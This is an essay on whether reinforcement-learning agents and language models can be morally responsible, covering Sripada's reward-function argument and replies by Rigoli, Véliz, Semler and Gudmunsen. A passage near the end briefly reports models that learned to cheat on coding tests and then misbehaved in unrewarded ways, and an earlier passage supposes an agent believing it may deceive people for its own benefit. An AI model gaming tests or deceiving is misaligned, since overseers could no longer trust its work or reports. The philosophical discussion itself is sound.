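An agent that refused a harmful order would be doing the right thing, but it might not deserve credit. People are morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish them for it. In a May 2026 talk at the First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium at UMass Amherst, Sripada argued that no agent built on reinforcement learning is truly responsible for what it does. He used the likeness between people and machines to question whether people are responsible, rather than to defend machines.

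### Cheese and grapes

Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which path leads to the cheese. But if it knows where each path leads and makes no mistakes, it will take the path to the cheese. In Sripada's terms, it cannot "knowingly and competently" choose grapes.

If the cheese were something bad and the grapes something good, this agent couldn't knowingly and competently do good, and it couldn't learn to want to. It learns which actions bring reward, but the reward function determines what counts as reward. Experience can therefore teach it that the cheese is on the left, but not that grapes are better. Sripada thinks it would be wrong to hold the agent responsible for its bad actions, because a designer or biology fixed its reward function in advance.

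Sripada's argument against responsibility identifies a particular part of the agent as the problem, so it doesn't need the assumptions behind two older arguments. Peter van Inwagen's argument starts from the idea that the distant past and the laws of nature may settle everything people do. Galen Strawson's holds that people are responsible for acting on a desire only if they are also responsible for having it.

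He considers several ways to free the agent. Putting it in a more complicated world doesn't help, since it will only make more elaborate plans to get cheese. Adding randomness doesn't help either. If the agent ignores what it has learned one time in ten, it will sometimes get grapes, and its average reward will fall from 10 to 9. The randomness makes the agent less predictable but gives it no more control over what it wants.

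One could also add a higher-order reward function that lets the agent choose between reward functions. If the higher-order function rewarded good health, for example, the agent might switch from cheese to grapes. But it could not knowingly and competently choose a reward function that was bad for its health, so the same problem arises one level up.

A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. It might at first believe that it may deceive people when this benefits it. It could then ask, as Kant recommended, whether it could rationally want everyone to follow that principle, conclude that it could not, and give the principle up. Sripada replies that another agent might have the reward function "do whatever your selfish interests require". That agent could reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, but would not be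 moved to act on it.

This reply defends his view of responsibility, but it involves conceding that the first agent could revise all its specific moral beliefs by reasoning. Developers would be glad to have such an agent, but they don't know how to build one because they can only reward what a rater or a program recognises as moral.

The last suggestion compares reward with Bayesian learning. Two people can begin with very different beliefs and still converge on the truth, as long as neither starts out completely certain and both see enough evidence. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada thinks this matches up the wrong parts:

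| Kind of learning | Fixed standard of success | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Reward function | Values of actions, and the policy |
| Bayesian | Accuracy of beliefs | How confident the learner is in each belief |

A weather forecaster may revise her beliefs about rain, but no amount of rain will change her goal of being accurate.

### Competence and blame

Sripada's argument depends heavily on the word "competently". He measures competence by the agent's own reward function, so an agent that knows where the cheese is and still takes the grapes has made a mistake by definition. In the same sense, a chess player who only wants to win can't competently throw the game. Compatibilists might say that this inability is no excuse. A man who knowingly hurts people because he wants to is just the sort of person they think deserves blame. Sripada can answer that the man never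 chose what he wants and couldn't have learned to want anything else. Whether that excuses him is a matter of intuition, and people's intuitions differ.

It also fits trained language models less well than the agent with the cheese. A finished chatbot usually no longer receives rewards, and what it learned may not match the reward function used to train it. The model that Tennant and colleagues rewarded for the two players' total points kept cooperating in a new game where defecting would have produced a higher total. Sripada could call this incompetence, but it means that one can't infer a model's aims from the rewards its developers used.

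Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't refute the origin claim. If a boy's reward function gives −1 for his sister's pain, he may avoid hitting her because it would hurt her, and keep doing so in new situations. On Sripada's view he deserves no credit for this, but he is still responding to a moral reason. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to show that AI systems are as responsible as people, because it may turn out that neither is responsible.

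Sripada thinks it plausible that people are agents of this kind, but calls this an open empirical question. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, he defends the related idea that people compare their options, such as a pay rise and evenings with their children, on a single scale of value. Critics reply that some processes lead to action without using value, and that different psychological systems don't share a scale. Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the activity of many neurons varies with how much someone values an option, but suggest that the brain may not represent value on a common scale at all. If they are right, people are less likely to have a single reward function that determines what they want.

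An engineer writes a program's reward function, but it is unclear what sets an animal's. Juechems and Summerfield take up this problem in *Where does value come from?*, discussing theories in which animals track their internal states and the states they desire. These theories leave open whether an animal can learn to desire something new.

### Learning what to want

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that it can. Rigoli distinguishes ends, which people value for themselves, from means, which they value only for what they bring. Evolution gave people some ends, such as food and avoiding pain, and probably some social ones, since very young children in every culture studied help others and seek their company. Rigoli thinks people acquire other ends by learning.

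Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on rats by Parkinson and colleagues. The researchers repeatedly showed the rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar water. Next they put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. If the rats had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar water, they would have had no reason to press the lever. They pressed it anyway, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

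The rats may instead have been acting on an out-of-date stored value, as an overtrained rat does when it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. The lever was new, so they couldn't have had a habit of pressing it, but the cue may have had a stored value that the sickness didn't change. If so, the value should fade as the rats keep seeing the cue without getting anything they want. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would fall from 1 to about 0.11 after ten presses. If the rats kept pressing for the cue long after that, Rigoli's interpretation would look stronger.

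In another experiment, Rescorla taught animals that a cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the cue. When the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the cue but still reacted to the tone. Rigoli infers that the tone had become valuable independently of the food, although nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear it. Something similar may happen in people. In a gambling task, participants avoided options that paid money alongside a cue they associated with punishment.

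In Rigoli's other route to new ends, which is more relevant to morality, people sometimes adopt the aims they see others pursue. Rigoli thinks this tendency may have evolved because it helps people learn from one another and cooperate. The daughter who comes to enjoy sharing because her father values it would be an example.

Sripada could answer with his account of how rewards become attached to new objects. Nobody is born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A child may watch them with his father and friends, and enjoy the company and the athleticism. In time the team itself becomes rewarding. Sripada says that only the basis for such attachments is fixed in advance, which here is the child's pleasure in company and athletic skill. He could say that sugar attached the rats to the cue, and that love for her father attaches the daughter to sharing.

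Rigoli and Sripada also seem to mean different things by "reward function". Rigoli means a person's present beliefs about how good each outcome is, which experience can change, while Sripada means whatever produces the signals that people learn from. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a problem that helps Sripada's case. If people learn their ends, they need some standard for whether the learning is going well, and that standard looks like an end they already had.

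But this answer makes the fixed part of the agent much less restrictive. Someone who can become attached to a football team can presumably become attached to strangers too, so a person who now cares only about himself might come to care about others by living among them. Sripada can point out that such a person wouldn't have reasoned his way there, but on this answer he isn't stuck with his present aims. The theory also has to specify what the basis for attachment contains, because otherwise one can explain any new end afterwards by adding something to the basis.

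De Font-Reaulx proposes that rewards are evidence about what is valuable, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, without first eating one and regretting it. This fits the idea that children take a scolding as a message. It doesn't remove Sripada's problem, because on this theory the underlying value people are trying to estimate never changes. People can also estimate it badly if the evidence is systematically misleading, as when someone's underlying aim is to eat healthily but sweet food gives the strongest signal.

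### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Reinforcement learning models can represent both a child's scolding and a rater's low score for a language model as a reward of −1. The child feels the scolding, but there is little evidence that a language model feels anything when it gets a low score. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't act for moral reasons, however well it behaves.

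A moral zombie, in Véliz's sense, acts just as people do but has no feelings. Suppose one is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot may offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's aching arms don't matter to it. Its "values" are only items on a list with numbers attached. Véliz thinks people need some experience of pain and pleasure to care about anyone else's, but they don't need to have felt every kind of pain, because someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour.

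She also argues that machines pursue proxies for morality. A program told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and if its designers added an exception for vaccines, it would make some other mistake. This is a real danger, but creatures with feelings face it too, as when a boy learns to avoid making his sister cry rather than to avoid hurting her.

Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Her examples included advertising algorithms and driverless cars. Today's chatbots often change their answers when a user gives them a reason, so her case now has to depend on what machines feel rather than how they respond.

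Semler replies that one can know what matters about pain without knowing what it feels like. An agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. People already rely on this sort of knowledge when they understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

An agent also needs a motive, and Véliz follows the philosopher David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't provide one. Semler answers that desires need not involve feelings. A teacher who wants a marker for the whiteboard may feel nothing in particular, but she still looks for one because she wants it. A machine without feelings could likewise want others to be well off, in the sense that this goal guides what it does.

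The best defense of Véliz's view is that everyone in Semler's examples has felt something. A person who can't imagine an octopus's pain has still felt pain, and perhaps that is why the octopus's pain matters to them. Semler acknowledges that nothing yet understands morality without being conscious, so the claim that something could is partly speculative. But Semler thinks defenders of Véliz's view have to explain what the feeling adds.

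Véliz cites psychopathic people as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions isn't enough for moral agency. Semler suggests that they may just be bad moral agents, or may have other problems with self-control. Psychopathic people can feel pain, so feeling pain isn't enough to make someone care about other people's pain. They seem to lack the usual reaction to a victim's distress, which Blair made the starting point of moral learning. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine could have a reaction that did the same job without feeling anything, and psychopathy doesn't settle that question.

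If Véliz is right, an important difference between people and present AI systems is that people can feel, and this difference does not depend on reward. Her objection would apply equally to an unfeeling machine that learned only from moral arguments, but not to a machine that could feel, even if its developers had trained it entirely by reward.

### Being designed and being brought up

Another possible difference is that developers decide what to reward a model for, whereas nobody decided that the boy would dislike his sister's crying. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) asks whether designing an agent takes away the control over its conduct that responsibility requires.

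Philosophers explore this with stories about people designed by someone else. In one by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which leads him to murder White years later. In another, by Alfred Mele, a being called Diana can predict the whole future. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that it will grow into a man called Ernie who does what she wants thirty years later. Ernie thinks carefully before he acts and has no idea that Diana exists.

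Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, say that Ernie could still be responsible, because responsibility depends on the kind of person he is now and not on how he came to be that way. Gudmunsen thinks Ernie is not responsible, and so has to explain how Ernie's history differs from everyone else's, since nobody chooses their genes or their parents.

Under Gudmunsen's proposal, Agentless Sources, someone isn't responsible for an action if its causal source is another agent's action. Roughly, the causal source is whatever most reliably makes the difference to whether the action happens. If a woman goes home from work, the source is normally her own decision, since she would have stayed if she had decided to. But if a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the source is the kidnapper's action.

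On this view, parents don't usually deprive their children of responsibility. Parents may be the source of some of a child's habits and tastes, but evolution, chance and the child's own reasoning account for much more, and neither evolution nor chance is an agent. A cult that indoctrinated a child from birth might deprive the child of responsibility. Developers usually influence their systems more than parents influence their children, and they can keep changing a system until it does what they want. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system is responsible, and suggests that developers might create responsible ones by letting them evolve.

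According to Agentless Sources, if a freak electrical storm gives a woman a completely new character, she can be responsible for what she does afterwards. But if someone had arranged the storm to have that effect, she would not be responsible, even if her character and ability to reason were exactly the same. Gudmunsen accepts this odd consequence. Others will take it as a sign that Frankfurt was right to ignore history. Sripada would see no relevant difference either, because in his argument a reward function from biology is just as fixed as one from a designer.

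It is also unclear how the test applies to a language model. Raters can reverse a chatbot's usual advice by changing which answers they reward, which suggests that the people who train it are the source of its behaviour. But much of what the model knows about morality comes from text by millions of people who had no plans for it, and models that learned to cheat on coding tests went on to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. Gudmunsen doesn't require that designers intend the behaviour, so developers could still be its source, but the case for this is weaker when their choices determine a model's behaviour less reliably. The answer may differ between a model's dispositions.

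Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to design than others.

As with Sripada's argument, one can accept Gudmunsen's view of responsibility and still think that machines can respond to moral reasons, which Gudmunsen believes is possible in principle. A girl whose parents had engineered her to care about other people's pain might deserve less praise for being kind, but if she helped a child who had fallen over, she would still be doing it because the child was hurt.
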